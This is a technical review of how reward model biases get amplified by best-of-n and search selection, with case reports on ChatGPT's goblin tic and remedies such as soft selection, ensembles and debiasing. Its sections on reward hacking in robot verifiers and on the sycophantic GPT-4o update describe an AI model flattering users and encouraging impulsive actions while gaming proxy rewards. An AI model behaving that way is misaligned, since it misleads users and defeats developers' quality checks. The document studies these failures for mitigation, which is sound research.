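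In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether two process reward models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen, respond to style or to logic. Rephrasing a solution, or making it wordier or terser, usually changed its score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes to the logic had inconsistent effects. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered its score from the Skywork model by about 0.8, but left its score from the Qwen model almost unchanged. When the researchers inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model gave some solutions the lowest possible score but did not change its scores for many others.

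Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. The high scores for corrupted solutions support this, but style may still distort search even though it changes scores only slightly. If the scores of the candidates for a step have a standard deviation of only 0.05, a stylistic bonus of 0.05 moves a candidate by a full standard deviation.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, found larger effects from features that can recur. They added redundant steps (such as restatements of earlier results) or confidence words (such as "clearly" and "by definition") to solutions without changing the final answers. Redundant steps raised a Qwen process reward model's score by more than 10 percent in 47.6 percent of cases. Confidence words also distorted scores.

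Tiwari and colleagues found that the same Qwen model barely responded to wordiness. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement, since a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 exceeds a 10 percent threshold but is only 0.05 in absolute terms. The method of combining step scores also matters. Tiwari and colleagues scored each Qwen solution by its lowest-scoring step, and extra steps can't raise that minimum unless they change the scores of other steps.

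If the solution's score is an average instead, Shihab and colleagues show that m extra steps change it by

m/(k + m) × (average score of the extra steps − average score of the original k steps)

If five steps average 0.60 and the two restatements that follow score 0.90 each, the whole solution averages 0.69. Filler therefore raises a solution's score whenever it scores above the average of the real steps. This is common in solutions like the one about daps, where early steps score low because the answer is still uncertain.

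### Choosing a robot's actions

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied selection among actions instead of text. They used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model generated N short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted the outcome of each. The score weighted safety and task progress equally. The robot carried out the first five control steps of the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeated for up to 200 control steps, so one episode could involve 40 selections.

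The researchers introduced three errors into the simulator used for scoring. One added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. The others made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The robot always acted in a separate, accurate simulation. The study covered 60 tasks with ten episodes each, and N ranged from 1 to 75.

| Selection | Completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
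|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, accurate scoring | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| N = 75, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| N = 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| N = 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier was slightly better than no selection, but lost much of the benefit of accurate scoring, especially for safety. Results clearly worsened as N grew only in some groups of tasks. In the most difficult tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 percent between N = 30 and N = 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. In a task of handing over a can of soda, noisy positions cut safe completion from 50 percent at N = 5 to 10 percent at N = 75, with no violations. When the robot had to place a banana and the arm was too weak, every episode succeeded, but violations rose from 40 to 80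 percent between N = 5 and N = 50.

Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and the single-task figures come from ten episodes per setting. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one for the soda task about one time in seven. The decline near people is better supported, since it persisted when they extended the comparison to 18 episodes per task.

They also counted decisions in which the verifier predicted no violation but the chosen action caused one. To isolate the effect of N under noisy positions, they reused the same saved decisions and always chose the most useful action that the verifier predicted to be safe. The count rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A filter based on the verifier's own predictions can't catch these actions. Part of the rise may be due to a difference in which decisions were included. With 5 candidates,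 the researchers excluded 268 decisions because no action looked safe. With 75, every decision had an action that looked safe, so the larger count includes situations that were probably more dangerous.

### The missing measurement

None of these experiments added a bias of known size toward a single feature to the scores and then counted how often that feature appeared in the search results. Shihab and colleagues measured how features change scores but did not use the scores to guide a search. The robot study introduced known errors, but each one altered many predictions at once. Cinquin and colleagues found that tree search returned solutions with fewer steps and less text than best-of-n did, but they did not establish whether a bias in the scores caused this difference in style.

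The planted-bias experiments of Zhang and colleagues would be simple to extend. A researcher could train a process reward model to favour a harmless word such as "clearly" and measure the word's bonus among candidates for the same step. They could then run beam search and best-of-n with equal amounts of generated text, using both this model and an unbiased copy, and count how often the word appears per step and per answer. If the word has a base rate of 10 percent and a bonus of 0.5, and the program picks the best of 4 at each step, the calculation above predicts a share of 15 percent at every step. If the share instead kept rising through the answer, that would suggest that each use of the word makes the next more likely, an effect the calculation leaves out.

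## Case reports from deployed chatbots

OpenAI has twice traced an unwanted habit in ChatGPT at least partly to its training rewards. Neither case involved choosing among candidates while the chatbot answered users, but both are relevant to best-of-n because reinforcement learning also scores sampled answers and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. It does this over many rounds, so small effects can add up.

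### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

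These are relative increases, and OpenAI did not publish the base rates. If one answer in 10,000 contained "goblin" before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 did afterwards. The company did not find the habit especially alarming at the time, and no drop in an evaluation score revealed it.

The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each one:

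| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the reason was the system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI placed before the user's message, which asked for a nerdy mentor with a playful use of language. But mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

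### The audit of the reward

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 in favour of the creature words. If the datasets were independent, a neutral reward would produce a split at least that favourable about once in 75 tries, so the link between the reward and the words is unlikely to be due to chance.

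The words themselves may not have earned the extra reward. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and OpenAI designed this reward to favour playfulness. The word could then have spread by trait hitchhiking, because it appeared in playful answers and not because it raised their scores. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The comparison alone can't establish OpenAI's claim that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures".

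OpenAI also did not publish the size of the bonus or the strength of selection. A 175 percent rise in the frequency of a rare word adds about 1 to its log-odds. In the earlier best-of-32 example, a bonus of 0.1 standard deviations would produce that increase in five rounds, and a bonus of a little over 0.5 would produce it in one. The goblin case is therefore consistent with either a slight bias that built up over several rounds or a fairly large one.

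### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It tracked creature words both with and without that prompt during training, and their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. This is a reasonable inference, but another cause that affected both conditions would also make the two rates rise together.

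The figures for the released models suggest weaker transfer. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions grew about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6-fold under the default one. The two comparisons measure different things, since successive releases can differ in many ways besides this reward. Still, how often the released model used the word depended heavily on the prompt.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. A playful style earns reward, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often in the answers it writes during training. OpenAI reuses some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate them, and the tic becomes stronger.

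A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 supports part of this account. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI did not report how common the tic was in the data or which models had written the examples, and the claim that these examples strengthened the habit is an inference.

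#### An independent test

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on answers that all mentioned a goblin, using one system prompt for each training run, and then counted how often the models mentioned goblins under other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, goblins were 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under the others, so the habit was mostly limited to the prompt used in training.

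An earlier round of goblin training without any system prompt changed the result. The table gives averages over three persona prompts.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68 percent probably came from the first round, which produced 46.4 percent by itself. But under other prompts, the second round seems to have added about 22 points, while persona training alone had almost no effect. This fits OpenAI's account, in which the tic enters general fine-tuning data and later training reinforces it.

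Zhao and colleagues also found that habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. They used supervised fine-tuning with a goblin in every training answer, so the model's exposure to the habit was far stronger than anything OpenAI describes. The experiment makes the feedback loop more plausible but doesn't show how much the loop contributed in ChatGPT.

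### Removing the reward and filtering the data

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. The drop is weak evidence of a change in the model itself. If Nerdy users had switched to the other personalities and seen goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66 percent with no retraining.

The company also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. It says these steps make overuse of goblins less likely, but does not report how often goblins were mentioned before and after. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded the Nerdy responses from the comparison, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

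OpenAI's employees noticed the goblin references when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The instruction suppresses the words without changing what the model has learned. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

The most useful missing evidence is a training run that differs from the original only in the Nerdy reward, which would show how much of the increase the reward caused. A second run that kept the reward but filtered the fine-tuning data would measure the effect of reusing the model's answers. OpenAI reports neither. It changed the reward and the data together, so even if a successor model stopped mentioning goblins, we couldn't tell how much each change contributed.

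OpenAI also investigated its own product. Outsiders can count how often ChatGPT mentions goblins, but they can't inspect the reward scores or fine-tuning data. The company had little obvious reason to distort a mildly embarrassing story, though it chose which measurements to publish.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The earlier case was more serious, because the favoured behaviour made answers worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

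OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give agreeable answers better ratings, so the company thinks the new signal probably amplified the shift.

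A made-up example shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal lowers an agreeable answer's score by 0.2, user ratings raise it by 0.3, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two. Agreement then raises the total only if user ratings have more than 40 percent of the weight. Increasing their weight from 35 to 45 percent changes the net effect from −0.025 to +0.025. Both values are small, but over many rounds they would push the model in opposite directions. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights or effects.

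#### What the tests missed

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company launched the update based on the user data, and later called this "the wrong call".

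The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on how users reacted in the short term. If users enjoy being agreed with, agreement can improve both the ratings and the test results.

Some evidence about the decision to launch comes from outside OpenAI. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to The Decoder, the version, known internally as "HH", won the A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. In OpenAI's milder account, hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, favourable user data outweighed the testers'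 doubts.

#### Evidence about the cause

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the user ratings. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had sycophancy problems. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and doesn't report training a version of the update without the user ratings. The addition of the ratings and the increase in sycophancy are both well documented, but the causal link between them is OpenAI's judgement.

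### Reports about Anthropic's models

The closest later case from another developer is reported in much less detail. IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic engineer's explanation of why Claude's writing had become dense and odd. After Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic focused more on mathematics and code, and trained its models heavily to write technical explanations for other AI models. Some rewards favoured text that a model could understand well, while others favoured text that people could. The engineer said that more training in mathematics and code had to come with more reward for concise, readable explanations, and that Opus 5.5 struck a better balance.

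The report contains no measurements of the rewards or their effects. Some of the rewards it describes depended on how well the writing served a different kind of reader, which is broader than a bonus for a particular word.

*Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports an analysis by Graphite, a marketing agency, that compared articles by ten models and by human writers on 9,974 matched topics. Opus 5.5 scored 19 percent lower than Opus 5 on a measure of how far overall word use differs from that of human writers. Even so, 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns appeared at least twice as often in its articles as in the human ones. The improvement fits the engineer's account, but word counts can't show what reward or training data produced these patterns.

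Changes in a chatbot's behaviour may not involve rewards. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about worse responses to three product changes: a new default amount of reasoning, a caching change that dropped earlier reasoning, and a system prompt edit meant to make answers less wordy. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API did not have the problem.

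## Tests of remedies

A developer can weaken selection, mark down scores that are likely to be wrong, or remove the bonus for a favoured feature from the scores. Researchers designed most of these remedies to stop true quality from falling, so their tests usually measure accuracy or a gold score rather than how often a feature appears. The effect on a small bonus for lists therefore has to be calculated. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below assume that 10 percent of candidates are lists, that the rest of the score is normally distributed, and that the bonus is 0.5 standard deviations of that distribution. Best-of-20 then returns a list 21 percent of the time, and the rest of the winner's score averages 1.84 standard deviations above the mean.

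### Weaker selection

Soft best-of-n makes the choice partly random, with

probability of picking candidate i = e^(λ·rᵢ) / (e^(λ·r₁) + … + e^(λ·rₙ))

Here rᵢ is the proxy score of candidate i, and λ sets the strength of selection. At λ = 2, a candidate that scores half a point above another is 2.7 times as likely to be selected.

With many candidates, the bonus multiplies the odds that the selected answer is a list by e^(λδ), while the rest of the score rises by λ standard deviations. Setting λ to 1.84 gives the same average gain as best-of-20, and lists make up 22 percent of the selected answers, compared with 21 percent under best-of-20. A smaller λ produces fewer lists but reduces the benefit correspondingly.

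Soft selection does help when many candidates tie. In the earlier pass/fail example, half of the candidates passed, and a tiny bonus for lists meant that 81 percent of winners chosen from 32 candidates contained one. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and a list adds 0.01, then with λ = 10 only about 11 percent of the selected answers contain lists, and a failure is almost never selected unless every candidate fails. This works because the bonus is far smaller than the score gap between a pass and a failure.

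#### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing the strength of selection. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and measurements of true quality, perhaps from a more expensive judge. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and searches for the setting at which slightly stronger selection no longer changes expected quality. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which true quality and score percentile have zero covariance among the selected answers. This covariance is the selection term of the Price equation, with quality as the trait.

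The method assumes that quality has at most one turning point. In the earlier counterexample, accuracy fell to 5 percent and then recovered. The slope is also zero at that low point, so a search for a zero slope could return the worst setting.

Best-of-Poisson draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds 1 and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. For scores expressed as percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. Its advantage is that adjusting one setting covers the whole range of selection strengths. It does little to counter a bonus in the reward model. With an average of 16 candidates, it would return a list 96 percent of the time in the example of five countries, compared with 97 percent for best-of-16.

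Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt. They made the proxy score equal true quality except at the top of the ranking, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this reversal covered only the top 5 percent of answers, the expected quality from tuned soft selection was about 10 percent higher than from best-of-n once n reached about 50.

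A gold reward model labeled 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and small proxies trained on those labels each scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were noisy. Where quality rose and then fell, the tuned methods kept the peak quality. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the proxy. HedgeTune detects only a fall in quality, so it would not correct a bonus for lists that leaves quality rising.

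#### Soft selection for robots

In the robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues tried four strengths of soft selection with 75 candidates. The table gives the best strength for each error in the simulator.

| Error | Completed safely, ordinary | Completed safely, soft | Violations, ordinary | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
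| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the gain of 4.3 points with the weak arm is only about 1.5 standard errors, and picking the best of four strengths makes a chance gain more likely. The best strength also differed between verifier errors, so a developer would have to know which error the verifier makes to choose it.

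The researchers also refitted the weights on safety and task progress. When the arm was too strong, the new weights fixed the decline in the hardest tasks near people, raising the share of episodes that ended safely at N = 75 from 70 to 86 percent. Across all 57 held-out cases, however, the new weights made little difference when the arm was too strong and made results worse when it was too weak.

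#### Caps on the number of candidates

Gui and colleagues tested a simpler remedy on their 65 combinations of task and reward model. They split each task's prompts in half. If the four highest-scoring of 32 answers were less accurate than average in one half, they found the best n there and capped n at that value in the other half. Otherwise they kept n at 32.

Caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations. Nearly all of this came from the six Python combinations where the top answers were worse than average, which gained 9.2 points on average. For Starling 7B, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron 340B, accuracy fell from the start and the best n was 1, so for them the remedy amounts to ignoring the reward model. A rank-based form of soft selection did almost as well as caps, gaining 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six.

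The test of the top answers was also only slightly better than a standard measure at predicting where a cap would help. The standard measure, how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, scored 0.972 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the new test scored 0.983.

A bonus for lists would not trigger such a cap if the lists were as accurate as the prose. A developer could still reduce the bias by lowering n, but the winning responses would score much lower. In the earlier table, going from about 450 candidates to 27 reduces lists from 31 to 21 percent of winners and lowers the typical winning score from 3 standard deviations to 2.

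### Penalties for uncertain scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse why best-of-n can get worse as n grows. They measure the reward model's accuracy by ε, its root-mean-square error over the base model's answers. If scores run from 0 to 1 and n is large enough, then, up to a constant factor,

shortfall in quality ≤ C × log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The shortfall is relative to a better way of answering, and C measures how rarely the base model writes the answers that this better way would give. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as probable. If that happens to the answers with the largest errors, the mean squared error among winners can be n times its usual value. With ε = 0.05, the typical error among winners can be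 as high as 0.2 with 16 candidates and 1 with 400.

Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n does about as badly as the bound allows, but a fixed bonus is much less harmful. If 10 percent of answers get an undeserved 0.1, ε is 0.032, and the bound's second term reaches 1 with 1,000 candidates. The actual loss can't exceed 0.1, because the bonus can't lift an answer above one that is more than 0.1 better.

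#### The pessimistic rule

Their alternative gives each answer the weight

weight = (score − c)/β if the score is above c, and 0 otherwise

The developer sets β, and the program chooses the cutoff c so that the average weight is 1. It then goes through the candidates, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If c is 0.6, answers that score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have weights in the ratio 1:2:3, whereas best-of-n would always return the answer that scores 0.9. The rule can make an answer at most (1 − c)/β times as probable, however many candidates there are, so the guarantee on quality doesn't weaken as n grows.

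The experiments used up to 8,192 candidates per question. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, the pessimistic rule had a higher average than best-of-n in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest gain came with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model and the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9 percent. The comparison gives the pessimistic rule an advantage, because the researchers report its results at the best β but did not tune n for best-of-n.

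The weight depends only on the score, so a list still benefits from its bonus. With a cutoff one standard deviation above the mean, lists make up 21 percent of the selected answers, and the score excluding the bonus rises by 1.83 standard deviations. Best-of-20 gives nearly the same result. The rule limits the damage from rare, very large errors, but the list bonus is a small, common error.

#### Caution

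In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues penalize individual answers that look unusual. They train a small network to predict part of the reward model's internal activity, using answers that the base model wrote. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for strange ones, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = proxy score − λ × (prediction error)²

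The candidate with the highest adjusted score is selected. The adjustment reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for exploring whatever its network predicts badly.

The researchers trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates, except in the second column.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model only, at its best n | With the penalty | Penalty only |
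|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 79.3% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 17.3% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented much of the decline. But on the two harder sets, a well-chosen cap on n would have beaten the combined score, and dropping the reward model would have been better still. The reward model was the small one trained on the OASST dataset, so a better one might have helped more.

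Part of the gain comes from enforcing the answer format. The prompt asked for the final answer on a line starting with "####", and the base model did not always comply. In one example, a long, wrong answer without that line ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the line from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right result but some break the format rule, and that the penalty filters those out. This filtering is useful, but it is different from recognizing sound reasoning.

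#### Why a familiar feature escapes the penalty

If lists are common among the base model's answers, the network is trained on many of them and should predict them about as well as prose. Lists and prose then receive about the same penalty, so the bonus for lists remains. If most of the training answers are lists, the network may predict prose less well, and the larger penalty on prose would add to the advantage of lists. The GSM8K examples support this concern, because the penalty there favours a format that was common in the training answers.

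The method's theoretical guarantee does not cover this kind of bias. It represents answers as points in a space and assumes that the reward model agrees with true quality in the familiar directions and errs only in the others. A bonus for a common format violates that assumption because it is an error in a familiar direction.

The penalty could counter a bias toward a rare feature, such as a brand name that appears in one answer in 10,000, if the name noticeably changes the reward model's internal activity. Repeated retraining would weaken even that protection, because the brand would become more common in the language model's answers, and a network trained on the newer answers would register it as less unusual.

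#### Best-of-Tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule to each prompt. They call a score distribution heavy-tailed when many answers lie close to the maximum score, which is a different sense from the one used so far. Their algorithm rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and estimates this crowding, κ, from the top √n candidates. It then calculates

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

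where κ₀ is a typical value of κ across prompts. At α = 1 the method is soft best-of-n, and at α = 2 its weights rise in a straight line with the score, as in the pessimistic rule. A prompt with typical crowding gets 1.5.

The tests used up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions. Hsu and colleagues report that the method reached higher true quality than the pessimistic rule and avoided best-of-n's later decline. They warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can be wrong when the scores have several peaks. *Sample, Don't Search* found two peaks in the scores from all three reward models it examined, so this problem may be common.

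Scores alone also may not be enough to show when to be cautious. Gui and colleagues tried to use the spread of the top scores, a different statistic from κ, to predict where a cap would help, but their predictions were worse than chance. The choice of α matters little for a familiar feature, because the weight rises with the score at every setting and lists keep their advantage.

### Ensembles of reward models

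An older way to detect doubtful scores is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. The developer can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that such methods reduce the loss of quality. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members often make similar mistakes.

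Later work has tried to reduce the compute that reward model ensembles need. For example, Ramé and colleagues (2024) average the parameters of several reward models into one, so that only one model has to be run. Developers still have to train every member of the ensemble, which Yu and colleagues argue is too expensive for most organizations.

Averaging cannot remove a bias that all members share. Suppose each member's score is true quality, plus its own independent error, plus the same bonus b for lists. The average over K members is

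average score = true quality + average error + b × (1 if the answer is a list, 0 if not)

Averaging the K members' scores makes the variance of the average error K times smaller but leaves b unchanged. Taking the lowest score also leaves b unchanged, because every member adds it. Penalizing disagreement doesn't change b either, because the members agree about lists.

Averaging can make lists more common. If quality and error each account for half the variance of a single member's score, averaging four members reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.625, so the same bonus of 0.5 for lists rises from 0.5 to 0.63 standard deviations. Among winners 3 standard deviations above the mean, the share of lists rises from 31 to 38 percent. Quality also improves, because its correlation with the score rises from 0.71 to 0.89, so a test that measures only quality would not detect the increase in lists.

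An ensemble of reward models helps if its members have different biases. If half of them give lists a bonus and the rest don't, averaging their scores halves the bonus. Members that differ only in their random starting points probably share their biases, because they learn from the same comparisons. If annotators tended to choose lists, as they did in the comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues counted, every member would learn from that pattern.

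### Removing the bonus

The remaining remedies change the scores themselves. The most direct example is Zhang and colleagues' reward model, which has separate outputs for quality and format. The developer uses only the quality output for selection. If that output is independent of format, δ becomes zero, and selection makes lists more common only if they tend to have better content.

The two outputs are hard to separate because the comparisons only provide evidence about their sum, so training needs another rule to push the effect of format into one output. There are also few examples of rare formats to learn from. Zhang and colleagues considered deleting every comparison that contains the unwanted formats, but found that this discards much of the data and produces a less capable reward model.

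Reducing one bias can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues compared the reward model FsfairX with OffsetBias, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce several known biases. In matched pairs, the preference for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 percent, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent. The fine-tuning had not explicitly addressed the bias toward lists.

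#### Editing the reward model's neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change a reward model without retraining it. They chose five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. On 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, the program sets each of those neurons to its median activity, so that it no longer varies with the feature. The edit affects less than 2 percent of the neurons.

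They compared this edit with two corrections for length, one that subtracts 0.001 points per character and one that estimates the effect of length by regression. The table gives results for FsfairX. The first three columns show accuracy on RM-Bench, and the last shows the average length, in characters, of answers from a Llama 3 model trained on the best and worst of five answers according to each version of the reward model.

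| Correction | Correct answer has the more appealing style | Wrong answer has the more appealing style | All pairs | Length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% | 1,881 |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% | 1,929 |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 2,345 |

The regression appears to have reversed the preference for style. Accuracy rose 30 points where style favored the wrong answer and fell 29 points where it favored the right one. The neuron edit reduced accuracy almost not at all, but it had little effect. The Llama model's answers averaged 1,968 characters before training, so the edit prevented only about 6 percent of the increase in length. With a second reward model, answers were slightly longer with the edit than without it.

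The edited reward model produced a better language model by one measure, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, which rose from 49.7 to 51.2 percent. But GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and it is poorly suited to testing a remedy for style bias. Zhang and colleagues found that it favoured bold text in 89.5 percent of matched pairs and lists in about 76 percent.

#### Getting the size right

Subtracting a bonus requires a good estimate of its size. If the true bonus is 0.5 and the developer subtracts 0.7, lists have a disadvantage of 0.2, and their share among winners with a score of 3 falls to 5.6 percent, below the base rate. If lists help readers, removing the whole preference for them also removes some information about quality.

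These methods also require the developer to name the feature in advance. Shinoda and colleagues did not include lists among their five features, and nobody would have thought to include goblins before OpenAI's staff noticed them. But when the feature and the size of its bonus are known, these are the only remedies that remove the bonus while keeping the full strength of selection.

### Auditing for an unknown feature

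A developer can look for unknown features that selection favours by comparing the winners with the candidates. Such features must be more common among the winners, whatever the reason selection favours them. The comparison doesn't require measuring true quality, because a program can count words and formats.

One pool of scored candidates per prompt is enough to cover every smaller n. Gui and colleagues use the following formula to calculate accuracy, and it works equally well for the presence of a feature. If the pool has K answers and n of them are drawn at random, then

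probability that the answer ranked j from the bottom wins = (j−1 choose n−1) / (K choose n)

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b items from a. With a pool of 64 and n = 16, the top answer wins 25 percent of the time and the second 19 percent. Adding up these probabilities over the answers that have the feature gives its expected share among winners for that prompt. The developer then averages over prompts.

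In the running example, lists would make up 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent of winners at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. This steady increase is easier to trust than a single comparison. A jump towards the ceiling of 1 − (1 − p)^n would suggest ties, and an increase only at the largest n could mean that scores vary more among responses with the feature. As a check, the developer can shuffle the scores within each prompt and repeat the calculation. Lists should then make up about 10 percent of winners at every n.

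#### Finding candidates for the audit

To find features that nobody has thought of, the developer can count every word, phrase and type of formatting in winning and losing answers to the same prompts, or ask a language model to describe how they differ. OpenAI similarly used Codex to compare answers with and without creature words, though it already knew which words to look for. If 10,000 features are unrelated to which answers win, testing them at the 1 percent significance level would still flag about 100, so the developer should confirm each finding on new prompts.

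The number of prompts needed to detect a change in a feature's frequency depends on how common the feature is. With one winning answer per prompt, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 percent requires roughly 2,000 prompts. Detecting a rise from one answer in 10,000 to two requires about 100,000. An audit with enough prompts to easily reveal a preference for lists can therefore miss a rare verbal tic.

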